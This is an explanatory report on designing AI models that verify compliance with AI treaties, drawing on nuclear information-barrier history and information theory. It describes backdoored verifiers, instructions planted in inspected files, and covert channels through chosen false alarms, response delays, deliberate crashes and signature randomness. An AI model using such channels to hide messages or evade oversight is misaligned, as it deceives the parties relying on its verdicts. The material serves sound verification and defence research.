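# Building an AI treaty verifier that both the inspected side and the inspector can trust

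## The two fears and the terms used to describe them

An AI treaty verifier is an AI model that reads the secret records of a state or company and reports to an outside party only whether their owner has kept an agreement. In arms control, states have long hesitated to accept limits when they cannot check that a rival observes them, and to open their own laboratories to the rival's inspectors. A verifier that reads all the records but reports only a single word might let each side check the other without either revealing its secrets.

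Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, say 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each state keeps its training code and logs of which jobs ran in its data centres, on how many chips and for how long. A verifier reads these files and outputs "compliant" or "violation". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through a rule of this kind with the United States and China in mind, using the size of a training run as a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later proposed an agreement led by those two countries that would restrict the scale of training.

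As of early December 2026, no agreement in force uses such a verifier. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to much looser measures. In September they settled on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of the agreement mentions no compute limit or inspection (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders seem further apart on anything broader (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The technology is not ready either. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih,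 Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the methods open to the two countries and concluded that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Host and inspector

The host is the party being inspected, and it owns the secret records. The inspector wants to know whether the host is complying with the treaty. Under a two-way treaty, each state is host at home and inspector abroad, so each has both fears.

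In this report, "verifier" always means the AI model. The term can be confusing because some technical papers use it for the inspecting party. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls the inspecting party the "Verifier", the host the "Prover" and the AI model the "Auditor". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also uses "Verifier" for the inspecting party.

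The model does only part of the task. Baker and colleagues separate checks on the computing that a state declares from the search for computing that it hides. A verifier that reads logs helps with the declared part, but it cannot find a data centre that the host never mentioned. Finding one requires other methods, from tracking chips to protecting whistleblowers.

An information barrier is equipment, with rules for its use, that takes in secret data and lets out only an agreed, non-secret result. The term comes from nuclear inspections, where designers kept the electronics as simple as they could. Arms controllers have separate terms for how each side comes to trust this equipment. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that its sensitive information remains secure. Authentication is the process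 by which the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the thing inspected. In the compute-limit case, the host has certified the verifier once it believes that only the one-word verdict will get out. The inspector has authenticated it once it believes that "compliant" means the records show no run above the limit.

Certification and authentication interfere with each other. To certify a device, the host may need to take it apart, perhaps with no inspector in the room, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes that access as a prime opportunity for the host to tamper. The same paper calls authentication an open problem in arms control, even after years of work and several field demonstrations. According to Marleau, digital computers make the conflict worse because they can carry malicious firmware. The host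 will want to own the computer and vet it closely, which leaves the inspector unsure whether the code does what it should.

### Who loses from which failure

A leak reveals the host's secrets, such as training methods, model designs or the military purpose of a project. A false clearance is a verdict of "compliant" when the host has broken the rule. It hurts the inspector, whose own state keeps limiting its training while its rival moves ahead. A false alarm is a verdict of "violation" when the host has kept the rule. It hurts the host first, because the host must answer a false accusation and may have to reveal the secrets that the verifier was meant to protect. Frequent false alarms also hurt the inspector, because governments stop acting on them.

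Any model can make honest mistakes. Deliberate failure is a different matter, and there the fears depend on who built the model.

| Who builds the verifier | Leak | False clearance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Little fear: the host has no motive to plant a leak of its own secrets | The inspector's main fear: a model that always answers "compliant" | Little fear beyond honest error |
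| The inspector | The host's main fear: a model that smuggles secrets out in its answers | The inspector fears that the host will learn to fool the model | The host fears a pretext for accusations |
| Both together | The host fears what the inspector slipped into its share of the work | The inspector fears what the host slipped in | The host fears the inspector's share here too |
| A third party | The host fears that secrets will reach the builder, or the inspector through the builder | The inspector fears that the host has bribed or infiltrated the builder | The host fears a builder that sides with the inspector |

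The columns overlap, because a false alarm can itself be a leak. A commenter on *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing*, which describes a working prototype, gave the example of an inspector's model that secretly checks whether the host uses a certain training technique. If the host does not use it, the model reports no violation. If the host does, the model reports a false violation. The charge is dismissed on appeal, but the inspector has already learned that the host uses the technique. The commenter thought this might be acceptable, since only a few bits leak even in the worst case. But that depends on which bits leak. It takes only one bit to reveal whether a rival has adopted a particular method, and an intelligence service might value that highly.

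### Weights, backdoors and other terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, often billions of them, called its weights. Training sets these weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting the numbers a little each time to improve the output. The treaty in the example limits the host's training. The verifier is also produced by training, so its judgement isn't written down as rules that a suspicious party could read line by line.

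A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. A verifier with a backdoor might judge thousands of test files correctly and still answer "compliant" whenever an oddly worded comment appears in the code. Theorems show that in some kinds of model, no practical test will find a well-made backdoor.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so a host that hands over the hash of its logs cannot later swap the logs without being detected. In Rowstron's system, the host fixes a hash for every file before the audit begins, and the audit stops if a file no longer matches its hash. The hash cannot show that the logs were true when the host wrote them.

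A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields a computation, even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which program is running. Both sides can use that statement to confirm that the model running is the one they agreed on. However, *Auditor in a box* notes that the environment is "agnostic about what gets executed", so it will run a model with a backdoor just as it would run one without. The hardware may also be vulnerable, and Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

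### Why use an AI at all

Inspectors can already use older methods to answer some questions about secret data. An article in Lawfare explains that with privacy-preserving computation, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. If checking compliance only required adding up the operations in a log, this would be enough and nobody would need to trust a neural network.

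It is hard to decide which computation to add up. Suppose the host trains a model in five jobs, each using a third of the permitted computation and starting from the weights that the last one saved. Each job is legal on its own, but together they make one training run at five thirds of the limit. A fixed test can catch this if its designers thought of it beforehand, but the host can then disguise the link between the jobs, or describe part of the training as routine testing. Someone has to read the code and work out what it is for. Rowstron uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what cryptographic proofs can establish and what people want to know. A proof can show that a particular program ran, but it is poorly suited to showing that a body of code does what its owner claims. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a related point about the rule itself, which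 is that a model's total training computation alone provides little information about covert development.

A human expert could read the code, but could not be made to forget a training method afterwards. As the security writer Bruce Schneier says of human go-betweens in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, "now the human knows the data." Human inspection of AI records is still possible if states are willing to accept that exposure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that states accepted some risk from inspectors near sensitive nuclear material, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for technology that does not yet exist. An AI inspector might let states avoid the exposure, because the parties can delete it when the work is over. Before the work starts, each party can also test a copy in its own laboratory for as long as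 it likes.

Rowstron has tested whether an AI can do the reading. The system let a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, explore the code behind 21 published computer science papers and answer questions from a second model that could not see the code. The first model could answer only true, false, unsure or error. The second model then decided, among other things, whether the code implemented the paper. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system's verdict was no in all 21 cases. With the right papers, it gave a few unexpected answers, which looked correct on inspection. It also detected that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described a question limit that the code did not yet contain.

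Other answers were less consistent. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers. Yet 18 of those 63 answers changed between the two runs, and Rowstron considers most of them borderline cases. A treaty would need a more precise question than one about "production quality", and a policy for close calls. The experiment also gives little evidence about cheating, because the 21 codebases were public and nobody had written them to deceive an auditor. A host could plant instructions to the model in its own files. Rowstron concedes that such an attack might succeed, and relies on the signed record of the audit to expose it later.

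### The model as a trusted third party

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind gave the fullest statement of the idea in January 2025. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues argued that a capable model can serve as the trusted go-between that two parties who distrust each other lack. They call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs the model may receive and the outputs it may give. In one example, which is close to a treaty inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to keep its code private. They agree on a model and a question. The model then reads the code and the database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

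The proposal requires three properties. The first is statelessness, which means the model must retain nothing from the data it reads, so that no secret can surface in a later session. The second is explicit information flow control, which means the paths by which data enters and leaves are fixed in advance, and the users can check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The third is a trustworthy and capable model, one that can do the task and behaves as the parties expect. As an example, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory.

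They acknowledge that this gives weaker assurance than cryptography, because the guarantees rest on judgements about a model and its surroundings rather than on mathematical assumptions. In a small test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check colourings of a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points. A colouring is valid if no two connected points share a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. A treaty verifier with that record would accuse most honest hosts. The task was a poor fit for a model, since a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring perfectly. Models have also improved enormously since then, so low capability was the most temporary of the proposal's weaknesses.

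Trustworthiness, the third property, is harder to achieve than statelessness and control of information flow. Those two mainly protect the host, and engineers can work on them from outside the model, with hardware and filters. The inspector's confidence in the verdict depends on trustworthiness, which the proposal takes as given. Shumailov and colleagues assume that "an initial vetting process" has already cleared the model of known vulnerabilities and backdoors and found it good enough at the task. They also assume continuous monitoring that can shut the model down if something goes wrong. They do not say who carries out the vetting, or how a party that distrusts the vetter could check the result. *Auditor in a box* likewise names a trusted model and a trusted box as its two underlying assumptions.

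A business and its regulator might get past this by choosing a well-known public model that neither helped make. Rival states have more at stake and more means of interfering, so Schneier's advice to test the model until satisfied is not enough for them. Testing finds ordinary errors, but a backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger, and the party that knows the trigger has a strong reason to keep it secret. If each side has only the other's clean test results, the inspector has little reason to believe a verdict of "compliant" and the host has little reason to hand over its logs.

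## Why the simple-hardware answer from nuclear inspections fails for neural networks

Arms controllers faced the same two fears decades earlier, in warhead inspections. Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. Under a treaty on warheads in storage, inspectors would have to determine whether a sealed container holds a real warhead or a dummy. A radiation detector can help, since every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material. But the gamma rays it detects also depend on which materials the weapon contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, point out that such measurements could let someone reverse-engineer the weapon.

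The usual remedy is an information barrier with only a green and a red light on the outside. Some barriers compare the measurement with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare it with a template, a measurement taken earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. MacArthur and Wolford (2001) observed in *Information Barriers and Authentication* that each side's demand is easy to meet on its own. The host could lock all the data away, or the inspector could watch every step, but it is difficult to satisfy both with one machine.

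### Simple machines and jointly agreed software

An early proposal closely resembles an AI verifier. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined an impartial inspector who could examine everything in a vehicle, send the other inspectors one bit to tell them whether it held contraband, and then lose all memory of the visit. In principle, both states should accept such an inspector. Since no such person exists, Sastre proposed an automatic measuring system with software that both states negotiate and no memory that survives a loss of power.

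Sastre also proposed that the host take the machine apart before the visit to look for hidden transmitters, and that the inspector's side take it home afterwards to look for tampering. The host goes first because a leaked weapon design is lost immediately and permanently, while a false warhead count discovered a few days later does little harm. But inspectors probably can't rely on the later check. In the workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (INMM, 2014), Philippe and colleagues at Princeton noted that a host would generally not let inspectors re-examine equipment that had measured a classified object.

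Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built a CIVET prototype in the early 1990s around a single custom circuit board. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how it worked. Four removable cards held all the machine's memory. One card carried the program, and another, which the inspector supplied, carried check data for every word of that program. Before the processor executed a word, a circuit compared it with the check data and stopped the machine if the two did not match. The machine had no operating system. The two sides were to compile the agreed source code separately, with the same compiler version, and compare the results byte by byte.

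Russian experts reviewed the design and praised its simple hardware and detailed documentation. They were less comfortable with the commercial compilers and software libraries, for which they had no description. They also warned that someone could alter the program to give a false output when it detected a hidden signal, such as a radioactive label on the inspected object. In an AI verifier, this would be a backdoor with a physical trigger. To address this, they proposed building the software in small modules so that reviewers could trace any inserted code.

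Sandia National Laboratories, also in the United States, took a different approach with its Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) treat the protection of classified information as the more important requirement and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. TRIS has two computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer reads the detector, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. A steel plate separates them, and they exchange light signals through pinholes in it. Once the measurement of a classified object begins, they can exchange only whole-number codes, each standing for a message fixed in advance. The red computer reduces the radiation data to 17 numbers and compares them with the template. The object passes if a standard measure of the difference is below 4.

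The inspector still needs to know that a machine from the host is running the agreed program. An ordinary hash is not enough. *Cryptography for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) explains that a compromised computer will display the hash the inspector expects. TRIS therefore uses a keyed hash. The inspector types in a number, the device mixes it into the calculation, and the inspector compares the result with that of a trusted, identical machine given the same number. A cheating machine cannot have stored the right answer if the number is new to it. However, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010) reports that the first TRIS contained a programmable chip whose data the software check did not cover.

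Russian weapons scientists who had evaluated Sandia's processor then designed their own. In *Trusted Processor* (2007), Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues use "hidden switch" to mean anything that lets a device give true results on test samples and false ones in real use. Such a switch needs a mechanism that alters the result and a channel that triggers it. They argue that reviewers with full documentation will always find any such mechanism in the software if they inspect it down to the "smallest indivisible component", a single processor instruction. To make this feasible, they wanted a very small program in assembly language and no operating system. They could not promise the same for the chip, which might have undocumented properties, so they put the processor in a shielded housing to keep out any signal that could trigger a switch.

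### The last look, and who supplies which part

Simple designs did not settle which side should be the last to examine the machine in private. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed a procedure that avoids this dispute. The two sides design the system together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Both sides then test the chosen copy in the host's facility and use it. The inspector's choice cannot hurt the host, because the host has certified every copy. If the host tampers with a copy, it risks the inspector taking that one home and dismantling it.

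The design rules matter as much as the sequence. MacArthur and colleagues ask for minimal functionality and fully inspectable components, and neither side may add a "black box", meaning any element the other side does not fully understand. They acknowledged that earlier projects had only partly demonstrated joint development and that, as far as they knew, nobody had comprehensively studied which on-site tests a host could allow. They also assumed that both states were committed to the agreement, and did not consider what would happen otherwise.

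Other researchers divided the machine between the parties. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposed identifying the modules that matter most to one side and letting that side provide them in a way the other can still trust. Sandia has since developed this into a specific design. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) uses a chip with configurable circuits because an ordinary microprocessor has surplus functions that someone might exploit. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) has the host supply the hardware that handles secret data, while the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also brings its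 own black side to receive the result. The host can trust its own hardware not to broadcast anything, and the inspector knows who wrote the firmware.

### Old chips, punched cards and bubbles

The Princeton group tried to remove the suspect electronics, or at least replace them with ones too old to raise suspicion. Kütt and Glaser built their barrier around an Apple IIe home computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s chip with 4,237 transistors. The chip's makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined, and the chip has little spare capacity to hide one. Hobbyists have also mapped it down to the individual transistor. The barrier's program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and adds up the squared differences from the template, each divided by the template's value. The object passes if the total is below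 an agreed threshold. In 300 measurements, half on a cobalt source and half on the same source with a little caesium added, the totals for the two cases were clearly distinct.

The template is secret, and the inspector needs to know the host has not swapped it. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) put it on a punched card that holds 512 bits. A simple mechanical reader can read the card, and the machine displays the card's hash, which must stay the same at every later inspection. The host can also cover the card with a mask that shows the inspector only a few agreed holes.

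Philippe and colleagues went further and proposed detectors with no electronics. In one version, neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles that a real warhead would bring the total to an agreed number. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test. If the two objects differ, each round has at least a one-half chance of producing a wrong total, so five rounds would expose a consistent cheat more than 95% of the time. An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspector could have predicted the total before the measurement.

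### How far the nuclear work got

This work produced prototypes and demonstrations, but no barrier that both sides of a real treaty have accepted. The Department of Energy used CIVET on warheads and components in its own exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. Britain and Norway agreed on a common design and each built a copy (Hoibraten 2011). Their joint exercise used cobalt as a stand-in for weapon material. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser wrote that no system had ever satisfied both a host measuring classified items and an inspector seeking high confidence.

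A year later Glaser and colleagues wrote that "no information barrier system has so far been successfully authenticated". In the one partial success they mention, the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no means of authenticating it.

The statement still seems to hold. Sandia's recent designs try to make authentication easier. For instance, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit boards arranged so that inspectors can X-ray them. No public report of an authenticated barrier appears to have followed. In October 2025, the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) still described authentication as a burden that barriers place on the inspector.

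Marleau's project tries to do without the barrier. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a detector, and a patterned mask rotates around it. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so if the objects are identical, the total count stays constant as the mask turns. In the proposed procedure, a simple counter with two alarm thresholds replaces the digital computer. In August 2025 the team tested two such instruments at the Pantex plant in Texas, on a pair of warhead-like assemblies without explosives, and showed that they could confirm a match and detect a difference. This is progress, but it came from making the device do less. The approach also needs a trusted object for comparison, and an AI treaty has no known compliant laboratory to serve as one.

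### Which assumptions fail for a neural network

Unlike the simple hardware used in nuclear inspections, an AI verifier adds an enormous amount of machinery. If it had 30 billion weights, a moderate size for a language model, and each weight took up two bytes, the weights would take up 60 gigabytes.

| | Apple IIe warhead barrier | Neural-network verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Program | About 4,000 bytes of machine code | About 60 billion bytes of weights |
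| Processor | 4,237 transistors | Billions of transistors on each chip |
| Material judged | 12 numbers and a template | Code and logs of perhaps millions of words |
| Test for passing | One formula and one threshold | A question in ordinary language |

The network's weights take up 15 million times as much space as the barrier's program. A reviewer who spent one second on each byte could read the program in a little over an hour, but spending one second on each of the network's weights would take about 950 years.

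More reviewers would not solve the problem, because they cannot read weights the way they read code. Kryukov and colleagues could break a program down into instructions because each instruction has a definite meaning, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another line if the result is zero. The smallest component of a network is a single weight, say 0.0137, which has no definite meaning on its own. Its effect depends on the weights around it and on the input. Researchers can sometimes work out what part of a network responds to, which is useful evidence but falls well short of showing that the network does nothing else. Under the Los Alamos rule against black boxes, neither side could bring a neural network into the room.

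Neural networks also lack a specification, which would remain a problem even if their weights were readable. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz), trust begins with a list of functions that all parties accept. If that list is "specific and complete", any function not on it is forbidden. Reviewers then compare the design with the list, the finished circuit with the design, and so on down to the working device. For a warhead barrier, the central entry on the list can be a formula. Sastre called the definition of a warhead the most delicate part of the work, and negotiators would have to argue about thresholds, but once they agreed, a programmer could enter the resulting number.

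Whether code is compliant can't be reduced to a number in that way. In the compute-limit treaty, the parties could agree on the threshold, but they would also have to define a training run so that it covers the five linked jobs from the earlier example and any other disguise the host might devise. If they could write that definition in full, an ordinary program could check compliance. They can shrink the problem by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code and asking the model only about a job's purpose or its links to other jobs, but a dishonest model could do the most damage on those questions.

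Brotz's framework also requires that a device have no function beyond those agreed. A general language model does not meet this requirement, because the abilities that let it read unfamiliar code also let it translate a poem or follow an instruction hidden in a comment. Nobody can list all its functions, so a reviewer has no complete list to check for extra ones.

When barrier designers could not rule out a hidden switch, they could fall back on blocking the signal that would trigger it. Kryukov and colleagues relied on this for chips they could not fully inspect. This works much less well for an AI verifier because the signal can arrive inside the evidence. The host writes the code and logs that the model must read, so a trigger could be an odd variable name or an unusual order of entries. A metal housing cannot block that trigger without also blocking the files. The Russian reviewers of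 CIVET had seen a version of this problem in their radioactive label. But CIVET's program was short enough for reviewers to trace what it did with its input, and most warhead barriers reduce their input to a handful of numbers before evaluating it. An AI treaty verifier has to keep much more of the detail because the host may have disguised what the verifier is looking for.

Using old hardware doesn't solve the problem either. A network of this size needs roughly 60 billion arithmetic operations to read or produce one word. Even if the Apple's one-megahertz processor could perform one such operation per clock tick, which is a generous assumption, each word would take almost 17 hours and a log of 100,000 words about 190 years. Using an old model works a little better than using an old chip, because weights published before anybody discussed the treaty are unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed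 at it. But they could still contain a general-purpose backdoor, and older models are worse at reading code.

Chinese researchers have proposed using a neural network for warhead inspection, and anyone who does so will run into the same problems of opacity that arise in verifying AI treaties.

### What simple hardware can still do

The nuclear designs are still useful because the whole verifier does not have to be simple. The parties could keep a large, opaque model on the red side and put a small, inspectable device between it and the outside world. That device might accept only two codes, one for "compliant" and one for "violation", and discard everything else. A chip as simple as the 6502 could do this, and both sides could examine it transistor by transistor. It could also release each answer only after a fixed time. Sastre wanted a fixed delay, as did Kryukov and colleagues, because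 the time a machine takes can reveal something about what it measured. An AI model that took longer over some files than others would raise the same concern.

Separate provisioning also has a counterpart for neural networks, in which the host supplies the chips and the inspector supplies the weights. The host then knows that the hardware contains no transmitter from the inspector. But the host cannot review the weights in the way it can hope to review the inspector's firmware in Sandia's design. The inspector's model could still use its one permitted bit to answer a different question, such as whether the host uses a certain training method, and the output device would pass the answer along.

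Simple hardware can also help show that the host is running the agreed model. Brotz distinguishes functional comparisons, which test whether two things do the same job, from exact comparisons, which test whether they are identical bit for bit. Only functional comparison fails for a neural network. Exact comparison works as well for 60 billion bytes as for 4,000, since the hash is equally short and the parties do not need to understand the file to confirm that it is the same one.

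Tolk's warning still applies, and the size of AI machines makes it more serious. A keyed hash stops the host's computer from replaying a stored answer, but a computer with enough memory could keep two sets of weights, calculate the hash from the declared set and then run the other. CIVET made this hard by having very little memory and by checking each word of the program on its way to the processor. A modern equivalent might be a small device on the only path between the storage and the AI chips, which would hash the weights as they load. Both sides would have to confirm that no other path exists and that the chips start out empty. That inspection would be demanding, but it would involve checking wires and memory rather than interpreting the weights.

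If that inspection succeeds, a matching hash shows the inspector that the host has loaded the agreed weights. Neither side can use the hash to check whether those weights can be trusted. If someone planted a backdoor before the two sides agreed on the file, every copy contains it and all the hashes match.

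## Limiting what the verifier can say

The two sides can agree on how much information may leave the machine before either trusts the weights inside it. It is sensible to decide this first because a limit eases the host's fear of leaks, whoever built the model. In the basic arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the host confirms that the inspector's test can output only "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room for leaking secrets. The approved program can add other restrictions, such as letting the test run the host's AI model without reading its individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has already used some of the necessary hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic.

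### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a verifier gives K answers, each from a fixed list A with |A| entries. The inspector then receives one of |A|ᴷ possible sequences. Call the sequence T and the host's secrets S. Information theory measures what T reveals about S as

I(S;T) = H(T) − H(T|S).

Here H(T), the entropy of T, is the inspector's uncertainty about the sequence before it arrives. H(T|S) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the secrets. It cannot be negative, and H(T) is greatest when all sequences are equally likely, so

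I(S;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ log₂(|A|ᴷ) = K × log₂|A|.

This derivation does not depend on the model, so the bound holds even if the inspector wrote the weights, agreed on a secret code with its own engineers and chose each question after seeing the previous answer. Rowstron relies on the bound in the Agentic Witnessing system, which allows four possible answers to each question and typically 40 questions per session, for a limit of 40 × log₂4 = 80 bits.

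At 80 bits (ten bytes) per session, the inspector would need six billion sessions to extract a model with 60 gigabytes of weights. A random 256-bit encryption key would be safe too, since the inspector would still have 176 bits to guess after one session. Scher and Thiergart discuss a cruder use of the same principle, a cap on the data leaving a data centre that would make stealing a model prohibitively slow.

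Short secrets could still leak. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, takes about 13 bits to state to three digits with its order of magnitude. One session could reveal six settings of that size.

Information also accumulates across sessions. An inspector who audited 50 data centres four times a year on these terms could collect up to 16,000 bits annually. The model would not need a record of what it had already sent, because the inspector could use the wording of each question to request the next piece. As an extension, Rowstron suggests requiring the host to agree to every question beforehand. A treaty could go further and specify the exact wording of the questions in its text.

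### Making alarms rare

Most checks on an honest host should end in "compliant", and an answer that everyone expects carries little information. If a share p of the verdicts are alarms, the entropy of each verdict is at most

h(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.01, this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per verdict, so a thousand verdicts carry about 81 bits, roughly as much as Rowstron's 40 answers. Without a limit on alarms, they could carry 1,000 bits.

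Expecting alarms to be rare doesn't protect the host, since a dishonest model could raise them more often. The limit has to be enforced outside the model. For example, a counter in the output device could stop the inspection at the tenth alarm in a batch of 1,000, and the parties would have to investigate before continuing. The cap leaves about 2.7 × 10²³ possible sequences, or 78 bits. If the device suppressed further alarms instead of stopping the inspection, a host that had broken the rule ten times could keep breaking it unnoticed.

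| What the inspector can observe | Most it can learn |
|---|---|
| 40 answers, four options each | 80 bits |
| 40 answers, two options each | 40 bits |
| 1,000 two-way verdicts, no limit on alarms | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 two-way verdicts, stopping at the tenth alarm | about 78 bits |
| One four-way answer that may arrive at any second within an hour | about 14 bits |

Only the answers the device releases count toward the limit on what the inspector can learn. If several verifiers read the same file and the device releases only their majority verdict, the inspector receives one verdict's worth of information.

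### Leaking through a false alarm

A false alarm can reveal whether the host uses a certain training method, as in the example from *Auditor in a box*, and a single verdict can be enough to make the inspector almost certain. Suppose the inspector's model raises an alarm on one prearranged file if the host uses the method. Suppose also that the inspector initially thinks the host is equally likely to use the method or not, and that an honest verifier would raise a false alarm on 0.5% of files. If the alarm comes, the probability that the host uses the method rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0025), or about 99.5%. If no alarm comes, the inspector knows that the host does not use it.

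The host would struggle to notice one extra false alarm, because an honest verifier with that error rate would raise about five in 1,000 checks, give or take two. If the host doesn't use the method, there is no false alarm to contest on appeal, but the inspector learns just as much from the silence.

Which file a verifier flags can convey more information than the fact that it raised an alarm. A verifier that deliberately raises one false alarm among 1,000 files can send the inspector almost ten bits through its choice of file. Five accidental false alarms would partly hide the message, since the inspector would not know which of the six was deliberate, but about 7.4 bits would still get through. Greater accuracy helps the host because it reduces false accusations and makes deliberate ones harder to pass off as mistakes.

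### Delays and crashes

The bound covers only the answers that the parties have listed. Anything else the inspector can observe, including how long an answer takes, can leak more information. If an answer may arrive at any second within an hour, the model could use the 3,600 possible arrival times to send nearly 12 bits, about six times the 2 bits in a four-way answer.

Rowstron proposes a constant response time, with 20 minutes as an example, but did not implement it. At 20 minutes each, forty answers would take more than 13 hours. Rowstron relies on irregular network delays to blur the timing of a model that runs remotely. These delays may hide small accidental differences, but they offer little protection against a model that deliberately waits five minutes to signal a 1 bit.

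A model could also fail on purpose. If the inspector can tell that it has crashed or stalled, a verifier with two official answers, "compliant" and "violation", has three possible outputs, which raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits per file. Rowstron's system already counts "error" among its four answers. Repeat runs should also count toward the limit, because a crash is one output and the rerun produces another.

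### Simmons and the missile silos

Arms controllers faced this problem in 1978, when the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report one bit, missile or no missile, to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The sensor would add a digital signature, a number calculated with a secret key. The Soviet Union could check the signature, but the United States could not forge it.

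Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, realised that the signatures could carry ten hidden bits, which would have been enough to identify a silo. He called such a hidden path a subliminal channel.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way to hide one bit in an encrypted message. The host receives a key that decrypts each outgoing message, so it can check that the message contains only what the parties agreed. The host believes the sender has one encryption key, but the sender has two. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host's check does not reveal which key was used. The sender uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. To read the hidden bit, the receiver decrypts the message, encrypts the text again with each key and sees which result matches the message it received.

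Signatures made larger hidden channels possible. In many schemes the signer picks a fresh random number each time, so the same message can have many valid signatures. A dishonest signer can keep trying numbers until ten chosen positions in the signature match the ten bits it wants to hide, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Simmons also showed that in some schemes a signature could hide as much information as the open message contained.

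The plan was never used. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency accepted the attack in theory but thought it was easy to prevent in practice, and that Simmons said the plan ended because of its cost. One reader of the blog doubted the historical details and suggested that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile, but the cryptographic argument does not depend on which missile it was.

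To prevent subliminal channels, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme that involves no random choice. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposes a system that provably has no such channel, with treaty verification as one of its uses.

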